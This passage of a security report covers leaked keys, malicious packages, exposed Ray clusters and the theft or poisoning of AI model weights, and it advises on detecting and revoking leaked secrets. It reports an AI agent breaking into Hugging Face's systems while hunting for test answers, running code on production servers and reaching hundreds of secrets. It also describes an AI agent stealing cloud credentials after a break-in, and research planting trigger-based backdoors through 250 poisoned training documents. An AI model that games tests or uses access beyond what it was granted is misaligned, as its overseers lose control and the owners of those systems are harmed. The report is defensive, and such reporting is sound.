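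The limited damage is also weak evidence of how well the defences would have held against a hostile intruder. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, told Fortune that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud service in a test mode that simulates the action without carrying it out. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Someone with the same administrative access could have switched the test mode off.

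### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, connected several weak signals and identified an attack. But it did not mark the alert as critical, so it did not immediately page the staff on call. The company acknowledged that this delayed its response and has since changed the system to page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

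Staff shut down the dataset service and cut off the agent's access. They then closed both weaknesses in the loader, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. Hugging Face also began replacing other secrets as a precaution, which made sense because the logs could not show everything the agent had seen. It hired outside investigators and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

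Two later changes more directly address how the agent spread. Processing containers can no longer reach the cloud credentials, and narrower permissions have replaced the shared access between clusters. If another dataset runs code on a worker, the intruder should find less to steal.

Investigators also had trouble getting help from commercial language models. Anthropic's models refused much of the work because it involved real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used its own machines to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company while investigators were still working out which ones to replace.

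### Ray clusters that accept anyone's jobs

The agent at Hugging Face had to find a flaw before it could run code, but an intruder can run code on an exposed Ray cluster just by submitting a command. Researchers use Ray, open-source software developed mainly by the company Anyscale, to divide training or data processing among many machines. Its job interface receives a command and runs it on the cluster, so a researcher can start a training run from a laptop.

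By default, this interface did not require a password, so anyone who could connect to it could run programs with the same access as the cluster's owner. Some owners exposed it to the internet, for instance by configuring Ray to accept connections on every network address instead of a private one.

In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported attacks on such clusters and named the campaign ShadowRay. Attackers had used the machines to mine cryptocurrency and stolen secrets and data from AI programs running on them. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a newer campaign by different attackers. Oligo discovered it in early November 2025, and it may have started in September 2024.

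The attackers first sent a small job to many addresses, telling each machine to contact a server they were watching. Contact from a Ray cluster confirmed that it would run their commands. They then sent that cluster a larger job that counted its processors and, as Wiz also reports, searched for cloud and database secrets. Finally, they used Ray's scheduling feature to run their program on every machine in the cluster. They needed no further flaw or password for this, because Ray is designed to distribute programs across machines.

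The job interface also displayed error messages from failed jobs, so the attackers could fix their code and resubmit it. Comments in the code suggest that they used a language model to write some of it.

Most of the programs mined cryptocurrency. They used about 60 per cent of a cluster's processors to attract less attention and hid their use of graphics processors from Ray's dashboard. One cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. When GitLab removed the account the attackers used to distribute their programs, the attackers moved to GitHub within days. GitHub blocked their account on 17 November, and they had a new one within two hours.

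#### Secrets on the machines

Oligo found security tokens and cloud credentials in the code, command lines and environment variables of programs running on the compromised machines. The attackers copied database passwords from the environment variables and configuration files of Ray jobs. One password gave full administrative access to a MySQL database used by a live application. A stolen password is a more serious loss than stolen computing time because it keeps working after the owner removes the miner and closes the cluster to the internet.

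Some machines also held private model weights, and one was connected to a shared drive with 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. The attackers could have copied all of this, but Lumelsky and Elbaz do not report that the attackers did so.

The number of clusters at risk is uncertain. In 2025, Oligo, which sells protection against these attacks, counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its first report. It acknowledges that some are decoys set up by security researchers, and it confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised. A single cluster can also contain many servers. The figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on the number of open training clusters.

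#### Why Ray's makers did not fix it

Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, disputes that the weakness, listed as CVE-2023-48022, is a vulnerability. It maintains that Ray is meant to run any code it receives, and that owners should run Ray only on a trusted, closely controlled network. Ray's documentation puts the responsibility for security and isolation outside the cluster. Anyscale has released a tool that checks whether a cluster is open to the internet.

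Ray's makers are right that it must run code to do its job. But it could check who is sending the code, and the attacks show that many owners did not follow the documentation. Because the makers did not treat the behaviour as a bug, they released no corrected version, and an up-to-date cluster could be as open as an old one.

A trusted network is also hard to provide at a university, where malware on a student's laptop may be able to connect to the cluster from inside the campus. A firewall that blocks connections from the internet would have stopped the attackers Oligo described, but not an attacker already on the campus network.

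Ray has since added an option to require a token before it accepts a job. A GitLab advisory links the option to version 2.52.0 and repeats the developers' recommendation to turn it on. Cluster owners who upgrade without turning it on still depend on network controls to keep strangers out.

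## What the intruders could do to model weights, data and training clusters

The credentials in these cases could have let an intruder copy models, alter them or take over the machines that train them. Most of the credentials allowed far more than anyone has reported doing with them.

| Case | Way in | Secret, its scope and lifetime | Who noticed | Duration | Possible harm | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
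| Microsoft storage link, 2020–2023 | Link in a public repository | Storage token with full control of one account, set to last until 2051 | Wiz | Almost three years | Copying 38 TB, replacing models | Wiz looked at the files |
| torchtriton, 2022 | Package name that PyTorch had not registered on PyPI | None needed; the malware collected SSH keys and environment variables | Not known | About five days | Logging in to victims' clusters | Theft of keys and files |
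| Hugging Face tokens, 2023 | Tokens in public code | User tokens, some with write access to whole organisations, valid until revoked | Lasso | Not known | Replacing Llama 2, BLOOM and Pythia | Lasso made a test repository and downloaded a private model |
| PyTorch build machines, 2023 | Code in a pull request | Temporary build token, then bot tokens and Amazon keys with write access to releases | The researchers who got in | Meta called it mitigated 68 days after their report | Replacing release files | One changed release title |
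| Ultralytics, 2024 | Command in a branch name | Build tokens and an old PyPI token that could publish releases | Users | 1 to 12 hours per release | Running any program on users' machines | Cryptocurrency mining |
| xAI key, 2025 | Key in a public repository | API key for at least 60 models, valid until revoked | GitGuardian | At least 59 days | Collecting the models' answers | No misuse reported |
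| Ray clusters, 2024–2025 | Job interface open to the internet | None needed; the machines held database passwords and cloud keys | Oligo | Perhaps 14 months | Copying weights and datasets | Mining, theft of passwords |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Malicious scanner in the build system | Long-lived PyPI token that could publish releases | A user whose computer crashed | 2 hours 32 minutes | Entering victims' accounts and clusters | Theft of secrets |
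| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Malicious dataset | Cloud and cluster credentials, some temporary and some reusable, with control of several clusters | Hugging Face | About two and a half days | Deleting or altering internal systems | The agent read five datasets and some internal records |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Unrevoked key in a public repository | Master key valid for at least 136 days, then a GitHub token with control of every repository | Upwind | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | Entering victims' accounts and clusters | Theft of secrets, attempts to use Amazon accounts |

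Outsiders noticed eight of the ten problems. Hugging Face found the July 2026 intrusion itself, and it is not clear who first spotted torchtriton.

Leaked keys stayed usable for months or years, while most malicious releases lasted only hours. A malicious release runs on thousands of machines, and some of their owners will notice a crash, a busy processor or a file that does not match the source code. A key in an old commit has no visible effect until someone uses it, and even then the request may look ordinary in the logs.

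According to the reports, security researchers had the most control over published models, and they had no wish to abuse it. The criminals in the table took passwords, keys and processor time. Nobody has reported an altered model in any of the ten cases, but the Microsoft link and the Hugging Face tokens were public, so others could have found them before the researchers did.

### Theft of weights

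Model weights are files, so any credential that can read the place where they are stored can expose them. This could be a read token for a model hub, a storage token, an SSH key to a cluster, or the cluster credential of a program that loads the model. A key that only allows its holder to send prompts, like xAI's, does not give access to the weights. A PyPI token can give access indirectly, if an intruder uses it to publish a malicious release that runs on a machine holding the weights.

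The best-known study of such theft is by the research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts on how to secure the weights of the most advanced models. According to the study, a thief would want the weights instead of the training code because whoever has them can run the model without paying to train it or following the owner's restrictions. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while RAND put the cost of running a model of this kind at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model processes).

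#### Size and outbound limits

RAND assumes that leading models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to monitor or prevent. The time a copy takes is

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

The table compares a fast connection of one gigabit per second with a strict outbound limit of one megabit per second.

| What the thief copies | Size | Fast connection | Strict limit |
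|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model | 1 terabyte | 2 hours 13 minutes | 93 days |
| A research model with 8 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each | 16 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 36 hours |
| 136 keys of 100 characters | 14 kilobytes | Almost no time | A tenth of a second |

A limit on outbound data can therefore give the owner of a very large model months to notice a theft, but it gives a university group with a small model only a day or two. It does not protect keys. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate use.

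A limit also protects only the copies behind it. Model hubs and cloud storage are built to deliver large files quickly, so a thief with a read token can download private weights at full speed, and the transfer looks like normal use. A laboratory that guards its cluster can still have a model stolen from a forgotten backup or a private hub repository.

#### How likely RAND thought each route was

RAND's experts scored how likely different attackers were to succeed with each method. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, 3 means 40 to 60 per cent, and 5 means more than 80 per cent. An amateur here is one person with a few days and $1,000. The lone professional has several weeks and $10,000, and the crime group has ten experienced people, several months and up to $1 million. These are some of the scores from RAND:

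| Method | Amateur | Lone professional | Crime group or insider | Major state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Widening access already gained | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising the machine learning supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reconstructing the model from its answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

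Three of the 38 methods scored as high as 3 for amateurs, and exposed credentials are one of them. This fits the cases, where finding a key usually took little skill beyond searching for it.

RAND scored how likely an attack was to bring an intruder closer to the weights, not the chance of stealing the model. It assumed an average technology company with basic security. A theft that needed three independent steps, each with an even chance of success, would succeed about one time in eight. The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts were especially unsure about methods specific to AI.

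*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a newer RAND study, applies the same approach to the techniques used to build models. Its experts rated exposed credentials and software supply chain attacks as feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The supply chain rating is higher than in 2024, but the two ratings are not directly comparable because they concern different targets. Limits on outbound data offer little protection for a training method, which may fit in a few pages of code or a short conversation. A token for a private code repository could therefore be as valuable to a competitor as one for the weights.

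#### Whether anyone has done it

As of early December 2026, no public report confirms that a criminal or a foreign state stole a leading laboratory's weights through a leaked secret or a malicious dependency. Lasso's test download shows that a leaked token can be enough to copy a large company's private model, though not necessarily one of its most advanced models.

RAND knew of at least one leak, and perhaps two, that permanently exposed one of the best models available at the time. It cites Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Neither leak is known to have involved a stolen credential. Meta had shared LLaMA with approved researchers before it appeared online, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer that had early access.

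According to press reports, two intrusions at leading laboratories came closer to the weights but did not reach them. In early 2023, someone got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of how the company designed its technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that the intruder is not believed to have obtained training data or algorithms.

In 2026, a group of outsiders used Anthropic's Mythos model without permission. They guessed its online address from information exposed in a breach at Mercor, according to TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. One member also had access through contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. Mercor had linked its breach to the March attack on LiteLLM, so a malicious Python package may have contributed to the unauthorised use of Mythos. The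 group could send prompts to the model but did not copy it.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only moderately reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the advanced state attacks they knew of never became public.

### Altered weights and training data

An intruder with write access can harm a model's users in two ways. The simpler one is to hide a command in a pickle file. The command attacks the computer that loads the file and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The other is to change what the model has learned, which also works with safer file formats.

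An intruder could add a backdoor to a model, which makes it behave badly only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. The changed model can still pass ordinary tests. Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of questions and compare its score with the expected one, and the backdoor doesn't change the score if none of the questions contains the trigger. Even if the trigger appeared in one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 random prompts would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including it, and an attacker can choose a much rarer phrase.

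#### The experiment with 250 documents

An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the training data. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

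The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers also varied the amount of clean data and ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

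They measured the effect by perplexity, which shows how improbable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i given those before it. If every token has a probability of one in 50, the perplexity is 50. The researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

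The increase exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. It worked on the largest model even though that model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1 per cent of the data, the attack would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

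Souly and colleagues also continued training a half-trained copy of Pythia, from a family of models that intruders could have replaced using the tokens Lasso found. They taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. It still answered normally when a prompt contained no trigger or only a similar phrase. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. In both experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

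The results do not show that 250 documents would be enough to poison larger models or teach more complex behaviours. The largest model the researchers trained was small by current standards. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, which they chose because they could measure it during training. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

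#### What a leaked write token leaves to do

Someone with a leaked write token for a dataset could easily add 250 documents to it. The change would cause harm only if another group trained on the new version, the documents passed that group's filtering, and their effect persisted through any later training.

With a token for a model repository, the attacker can skip the dataset and train the backdoor into a copy of the model on their own machine. Several obstacles remain:

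- The altered copy has to perform about as well as the original, or users may notice.
- The owner has to overlook the new commit in the repository's history.
- People have to download the new file. Scripts that specify an older commit will keep fetching the original.
- The attacker has to get the trigger into text that the victim's model reads. This is easy if the model summarises public web pages and hard if it runs only on a laboratory's own data.

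A command hidden in a pickle file avoids the first and last of these problems, so an attacker who wants keys or quick money has little reason to build a backdoor into the weights. Backdoors are more useful to someone who wants to influence a particular model's answers over a long period.

### Misuse of clusters

Stolen computing time is the easiest harm to price. The largest Ray cluster that Oligo described would cost more than $3 million a year to rent, and the attackers typically used about 60 per cent of a cluster's processors. If those processors account for the same share of the rental cost, a month of mining there would use at least $150,000 worth of computing. A miner also slows every training run on the machine, and for a university group that delay may matter more than the money.

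Stolen secrets can also give quick access to other systems. On 10 May 2026, the security company Sysdig recorded an intrusion through a public server for Marimo, a Python notebook program. According to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, the intruder took two cloud credentials from the machine and used them to get an SSH private key from Amazon's secret store. The intruder had copied a database less than an hour after the break-in. Sysdig believes an AI agent carried out everything after the break-in.

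An intruder can also use one organisation's machines to attack another. The agent that broke into Hugging Face launched its attack from a service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. Forlini reports that OpenAI later counted four accounts on four public services that its models had entered. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also accessed hundreds of secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems.

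An intruder who controls a training cluster could also tamper with the data or the saved weights during a training run, before the owner has published a version to compare against. None of the reports on these cases describes anyone doing this.

### Whether the risks are overstated

The danger to models is arguably smaller than the intruders' access suggests, because most known attackers wanted money or credentials. A cryptocurrency miner starts earning immediately and stolen keys are easy to sell, while a backdoored model has few obvious buyers.

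The Hugging Face intrusion was unusual because the agent was looking for the answers to a test, but it too left the public models alone. Most of its actions failed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. However, an automated attacker loses very little when an attempt fails, and Hugging Face concluded that such tools make long, patient campaigns cheaper to run.

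Tampering is harder to notice than theft, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that it has not happened. A cryptocurrency miner overloads processors, and a thief who uses a stolen cloud key may run up a bill, but a backdoor in a model has no visible effect until someone supplies the trigger. If five public models contained backdoors and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of discovery, there would be a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that nobody had found any of them. These numbers are invented and do not show that such models exist.

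An owner who kept a clean copy of a model file, or just its hash, can detect an alteration without knowing what triggers the backdoor. Theft may be harder to notice than tampering on a model hub, where a repository's history records changes but not downloads.

Poisoned training data is harder to rule out. If the data was poisoned before training began, even the first finished model contains the backdoor, so its owner has no clean version to compare it with.

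## Finding, revoking and limiting leaked secrets

A leak is easiest to stop on the author's computer, before the key enters Git's history. After an upload, the owner may have only minutes before strangers copy the key.

### Before the commit

A program can read its keys from environment variables or from a settings file that Git ignores, so that the code contains only their names. Larger groups can use a secret manager, a service that stores keys and gives them to approved programs when they run. But HashiCorp's *Manage leaked secrets* warns that teams put keys in their code when the proper route involves complex approvals. HashiCorp has an interest in this claim because it sells a secret manager, but it is plausible that a student with a deadline would do the same.

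Notebooks need an extra step because a key read from the environment can still end up in the outputs. The free tool nbstripout can clear the outputs from the version that Git records and leave them in the author's copy. It would have protected the student who printed her token. But the published notebook also loses its figures and results, which researchers often want readers to see.

A scanner can then check each commit. *Credential Scanning* describes the set-up used by the software project QDash. Gitleaks runs on the developer's computer and blocks any commit that contains a known key pattern. TruffleHog later searches the project's history in the build system and reports only keys that work. The local check is more useful because it runs before anything leaves the computer, but Git does not install it for people who clone the project, and anyone can skip it with a single option.

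### At upload

GitHub's push protection scans incoming files and refuses the upload if it recognises a key. The author sees the type of key and can either remove it from the commits or ask to bypass the block. Deleting the key in a new commit is not enough, because the upload would still include the earlier commit that contains it. GitHub turned the feature on by default for public repositories in February 2024 (GitHub, *Keeping secrets out of public repositories*, 2024).

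There are two versions, which GitHub's *About push protection* describes:

| | Protection for users | Protection for repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting | On | Off |
| What it covers | One person's uploads to any public repository | Everyone's uploads to the chosen repository |
| Alert after a bypass | None | Yes |

With repository protection, anyone who can write to the repository can normally bypass a block by giving a reason. GitHub opens an alert if the person promises to fix the problem later, but creates a closed alert if they call the key a test key or a false positive, so a mislabelled key is easy to overlook. Organisations can require a reviewer to approve each bypass.

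The default protection does not check uploads to private repositories, so a group that makes its repository public when it publishes its paper may expose keys already in the commit history.

Push protection also misses many secrets by design. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting secret scanning*, it blocks only the most identifiable patterns, which cause the fewest false alarms, and may miss older versions of a token. For example, it recognises recent Azure storage keys but not those in the old format. Generic secrets, such as passwords and database logins, are a larger gap, making up more than half of the leaks GitGuardian detects, according to Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later*.

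Hugging Face's scanner only emails the author, and by then the key is already online. It sends no email for some working keys, because a network error can make its test of the key fail, according to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*. Users can also turn the emails off.

Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports that a 2026 scan of Hugging Face's public datasets found 221,303 different working keys in 6,003 datasets. Ayrey works for Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog and sells scanning. The keys included 787 Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 had write access. Hugging Face automatically revokes its own tokens when someone uploads them to an Enterprise organisation's public repository, but doesn't do this for other accounts.

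Most of the Hugging Face tokens that Ayrey could trace were in text copied from elsewhere, and only 63 came from the owner's own uploads. Emailing the dataset's author does little about the copied tokens, because the author cannot revoke someone else's key and may not know whose it is.

### Block and bypass figures

GitHub's public figures do not show what share of leaks push protection prevents. In April 2025, GitHub reported that it was blocking several secrets a minute and had blocked millions since it changed the default. It also reported that more than 39 million secrets had leaked across GitHub in 2024, or about 74 a minute. Push protection would therefore seem to stop only a small share of leaks, but the two figures may count different kinds of secret.

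How often developers bypass push protection is also unknown. Organisations can see how many of their own secrets GitHub blocked and how many their staff let through, according to GitHub's *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations*, but GitHub does not appear to publish totals across all organisations. Basak and colleagues' *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) cites a survey at one company where developers bypassed scanner alerts, but does not give a rate.

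### When GitHub tells the service that issued the key

GitHub also runs a partner programme for keys that have already become public:

1. A service gives GitHub the pattern of its keys.
2. GitHub searches public commits for that pattern.
3. It reports each match to the service.
4. The service revokes the key, restricts it or warns the owner.

Hundreds of services take part, including Amazon's cloud, Google Cloud, Meta and OpenAI. The best evidence that the programme helps comes from Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live*, which found that Amazon keys leaked on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those leaked on GitLab or Bitbucket. GitLab's scanning is off by default, and Bitbucket has none for its cloud repositories. More outside researchers watch GitHub and write to the owners of leaked keys, which could also explain part of the difference.

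Amazon restricts a reported key instead of revoking it, presumably because revocation could stop the owner's running services. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* reports that the restriction still permits many damaging actions. Owners can also easily ignore it. In August 2026, Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* found the restriction on 929 of 7,590 active user accounts with leaked keys. Of those 929 accounts, 112 had a version that Amazon stopped applying in 2023, so their keys still worked about three years or more after Amazon flagged them.

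Google seems to be stricter with keys for its Gemini models, though the evidence is an anecdote. In 2026, a developer named Anand had a coding agent scan about 5,000 students' GitHub accounts. When the scan was about 15 per cent done, he tried the leaked Gemini keys, and Google rejected most of them with a message that someone had reported the key as leaked. Ten others still worked after being public for many months.

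A partner programme covers only the places the host searches. GitHub revokes its own tokens when they leak publicly, yet Ayrey found 349 working GitHub tokens in Hugging Face datasets, 223 of them with full write access to repositories. He found no working tokens for PyPI or npm, which may mean those indexes revoke leaked tokens more effectively.

### How soon strangers use a leaked key

Researchers study the use of leaked keys by publishing some on purpose and recording every use. For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put Amazon keys in 75 private repositories and made each repository public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. The switch from private to public resembles what happens when a research group releases its code.

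The first use came after 6 minutes, while Amazon took between 4.5 and 9 hours to apply its restriction. Making the repository private again did not help once someone had copied the key. Of the 139 uses by outsiders, 38 came after it was private again.

Most of these uses did no harm. One operation made 126 of them, and it only checked repeatedly that the keys worked. Another visitor listed machines and databases, but in only two of the repositories. Codatus had an interest in alarming results because it was building a tool to warn owners when a repository becomes public and planned to sell it. However, other experiments found similar times. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* measured an average of 17 minutes to the first attempt. Truffle Security recorded 43 uses in the first hour on GitHub, two on GitLab and none on Bitbucket in 48 hours, though it used only three repositories.

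Serious misuse of a leaked key can begin long after the leak. The security company Permiso planted a key to Amazon's model service on GitHub and saw the first attempts to use it within minutes. According to SC Media, heavy use began about 40 days later, when intruders ran more than 75,000 prompts. Revoking a key can therefore still prevent most of the damage, even if the owner misses the first few minutes.

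Other intruders use leaked keys right away. In November 2025, someone found Amazon keys in public storage that held data for AI models and gained administrator rights in under 10 minutes, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*.

### How long leaked keys keep working

Most owners do not revoke their leaked keys. In each row below, the keys worked when the researchers first found them.

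| Keys | Where they leaked | When retested | Still valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from autumn 2023 | GitHub | After 31 days | 74% |
| More than 22,000 found in autumn 2025 | GitLab and Bitbucket | After six months | 80.9% |
| GitGuardian's 2025 group | GitHub | January 2026 | 77% |
| GitGuardian's 2022 group | GitHub | January 2026 | 64% |
| 10,616 Amazon keys found from 2022 to 2026 | GitHub, Hugging Face and elsewhere | August 2026 | 88% |

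The first row comes from Leon's *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, which found that owners who revoked a key usually did so within three days. GitGuardian's figures fit this pattern, with 70 per cent of the 2024 group and 66 per cent of the 2023 group still valid. The groups contain different keys, but the small difference between them suggests that owners who don't revoke a key quickly often never revoke it.

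The second row is the most discouraging because Truffle Security had already told the owners or the issuing services about the leaks. The last row suggests one reason for the neglect. Among the accounts whose bills Truffle Security could read, the median cost in July 2026 was three cents. Many of these keys probably belong to abandoned experiments that no longer cost the owner anything. These figures all come from companies that sell secret scanning, but the figures agree closely enough that the general result is credible.

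### Limiting what a stolen key can do

Because so many leaked keys stay valid, it helps to limit what each key can do. Suppose a university lab has 40 repositories on a model hub, and someone publishes a notebook containing a write token. A stranger's program copies the token six minutes later. The lab learns of the leak after 59 days, which is how long xAI's first key kept working after GitGuardian's warning.

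| | Permanent token for the whole organisation | One-hour token for one repository, created at 9:50 |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories the stranger can change | 40 | 1 |
| Time available to the stranger | Almost 59 days | 44 minutes |
| Repositories × hours | About 56,600 | About 0.7 |
| What the lab must check | 59 days of changes to 40 repositories | 44 minutes of changes to one |

The safety gain is smaller than the third row suggests. A program with a leaked token can replace a model within minutes, and the altered file stays online after the token expires. The narrow scope still protects the other 39 repositories, and the short lifetime makes the token useless to anyone who later finds it in an old commit.

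Short key lifetimes also fail if each new key leaks. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds* describes an experiment in which Clutch replaced keys every hour and leaked each new one. Strangers misused them at the same rate as before. The result applies to a notebook that prints the current token on every run, but it is weak evidence against replacing a key that leaked once.

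Nobody wants to create a new token by hand every hour. A build system can get one for each job instead:

1. The system gives the job a signed statement that names its repository and workflow.
2. The job presents the statement to the service it needs.
3. The service checks the signature and compares the names with a rule that the project set earlier.
4. If they match, the service issues a token that soon expires.

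PyPI's trusted publishing works this way, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* now lists trusted publishers among the hub's security features. Malicious code running in the job can still use the temporary token.

Permanent keys are harder to avoid on a university's own machines. Demirkapi explains in *Secrets and Shadows* that programs outside Amazon's cloud still need a permanent key to obtain temporary ones, and that using the permanent key directly is easiest.

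Spending caps limit the loss from stolen model keys. Ayrey puts the default cap for new paying accounts at $100 a month at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He found 768 working keys for the two companies, so thieves could spend up to $76,800 a month even if every account had the lowest cap. The highest caps are $50,000 a month at OpenAI and $200,000 at Anthropic, so a well-funded lab should set its own lower limit. A budget alert is weaker because it warns the owner without stopping the spending, and only 9.5 per cent of the Amazon accounts that Truffle Security could check had one. Neither caps nor alerts prevent a thief from reading data.

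Some secret managers never give the program a key. In the system Kenney and colleagues tested, an AI agent names the service it wants to contact, and the manager adds the key to the outgoing request. The agent's code could not find the key in any of the 16 tests, and the key never reached an unrelated website. The tests were few, and the researchers work for the company that makes the system. They acknowledge that the system does not narrow a key's permissions, so an agent tricked by malicious text could still delete files if the key allows it.

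### Revoke, check the logs, then clean the history

The owner should revoke a publicly leaked key first, then check whether anyone used it, and only then decide whether to clean the repository. GitHub's *Respond to a security incident* recommends searching the audit log for new tokens and changed permissions, the repository's activity view for unexpected uploads, and the workflow records for suspicious jobs. If the key belongs to another service, that service's logs matter more. A log that shows no misuse is only moderately reassuring, since an intruder may have deleted records, as one did at LiteLLM.

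People often start by removing the key because they can see it in the file but can't see whether it still works. Leon found that the key still worked in more than half of the cases where it had disappeared from GitHub. Truffle Security found that, among repositories with keys that were still live, 33 per cent had only had the file overwritten. Another 2.3 per cent had been deleted or made private, which can make matters worse because the owner may no longer be able to tell which key to revoke.

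Krebs on Security's *CISA Admin Leaked AWS GovCloud Keys on Github* (2026) reported on 18 May that a contractor for CISA, a US security agency, had published passwords and cloud keys in a public GitHub repository. The repository went offline within hours, but Truffle Security's *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported* describes rebuilding it from public archives and finding a key that still worked on 20 May. The key allowed anyone holding it to read the code and change the settings of every repository in a CISA organisation on GitHub. It had stopped working by the next day, but some less powerful tokens remained valid.

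The delay occurred because CISA had to follow at least ten different procedures with six or more suppliers, and because some keys were hard to identify. One password was encoded twice, and GitHub's scanner does not decode such text. A list of keys and where to revoke each one would save time in such an emergency.

GitGuardian's *What to do if you expose a secret* advises teams not to revoke a key until they know what it opens and what will break. This is reasonable for a key that leaked in a private chat and keeps a hospital system running. Revoking a research key on public GitHub too soon would probably make a training run fail or break a demo, which is usually better than leaving the key to strangers. Some services allow two keys at once, so the owner can switch to a new one before cancelling the old one.

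Revocation can also be automatic. Truffle Security built a workflow that scans each upload and revokes any working GitHub token it finds. In a demonstration, this took 12 seconds, well ahead of the first stranger in Codatus' experiment. Automatic revocation works only with services that let a program revoke a key.

### Small groups and shared clusters

Few laboratories or universities appear to publish their rules for handling secrets, and companies mostly describe their practice after an incident. For example, Microsoft extended its scans after the storage link leaked, and Hugging Face removed organisation tokens after the Spaces intrusion. The Turing Way, a community handbook on research practice, offers more general guidance in *What do you do if you inadvertently expose sensitive data on GitHub?*, which also warns against relying on deletion.

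A group without security staff cannot count on an outsider to warn it. GitGuardian emailed Codatus about only nine of its 75 repositories. A warning may also go to the student who made the commit and has since graduated. A few habits cost little:

- Turn on push protection for each public repository, which is free.
- Scan the whole history before making a private repository public, or publish the final files in a new repository with no history.
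- Record who created each key and where to revoke it, and go through the list whenever someone leaves.

On a shared cluster, each person needs their own token. If a group shares one, nobody can tell from the logs who used it, and revoking it stops everyone's work. A job that only downloads a model should have a read-only token. Only the owner should be able to read the token file, and users should not type a key as part of a command, because other people on the machine can often see running commands.

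### Reporting someone else's leak

Someone who finds a leaked key may have no clear way to report it. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* reports that many of the AI companies Wiz tried to warn had no official channel for reporting leaks. Truffle Security reported the CISA key through the journalist Brian Krebs. A small project can avoid this problem by providing a contact address that several people read.

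Warning owners individually does not work for very large numbers of leaks. Ayrey considered it unrealistic to email the owners of 221,303 keys, so he asked the issuing services to revoke them in bulk. Without their help, he writes, the list is "just a spreadsheet nobody can act on". GitHub added a way to report a leaked GitHub token directly from a scanning alert (GitHub, *Secret scanning*, 2024), and Hugging Face accepts leaked hub tokens from anyone. A prankster could use such a service to interrupt someone's work, but only with a key that a thief could already have used to do more harm.

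## Keeping malicious packages and model files out

A malicious package or model file can steal keys even from a lab that handles them well. Some defences on the user's side reject a file that is too new or differs from the expected one. Others make it harder for an attacker to publish under a project's name, or make a release easier to trace afterwards. The table shows estimates of how well each defence would have worked against four package attacks if it had already been in place.

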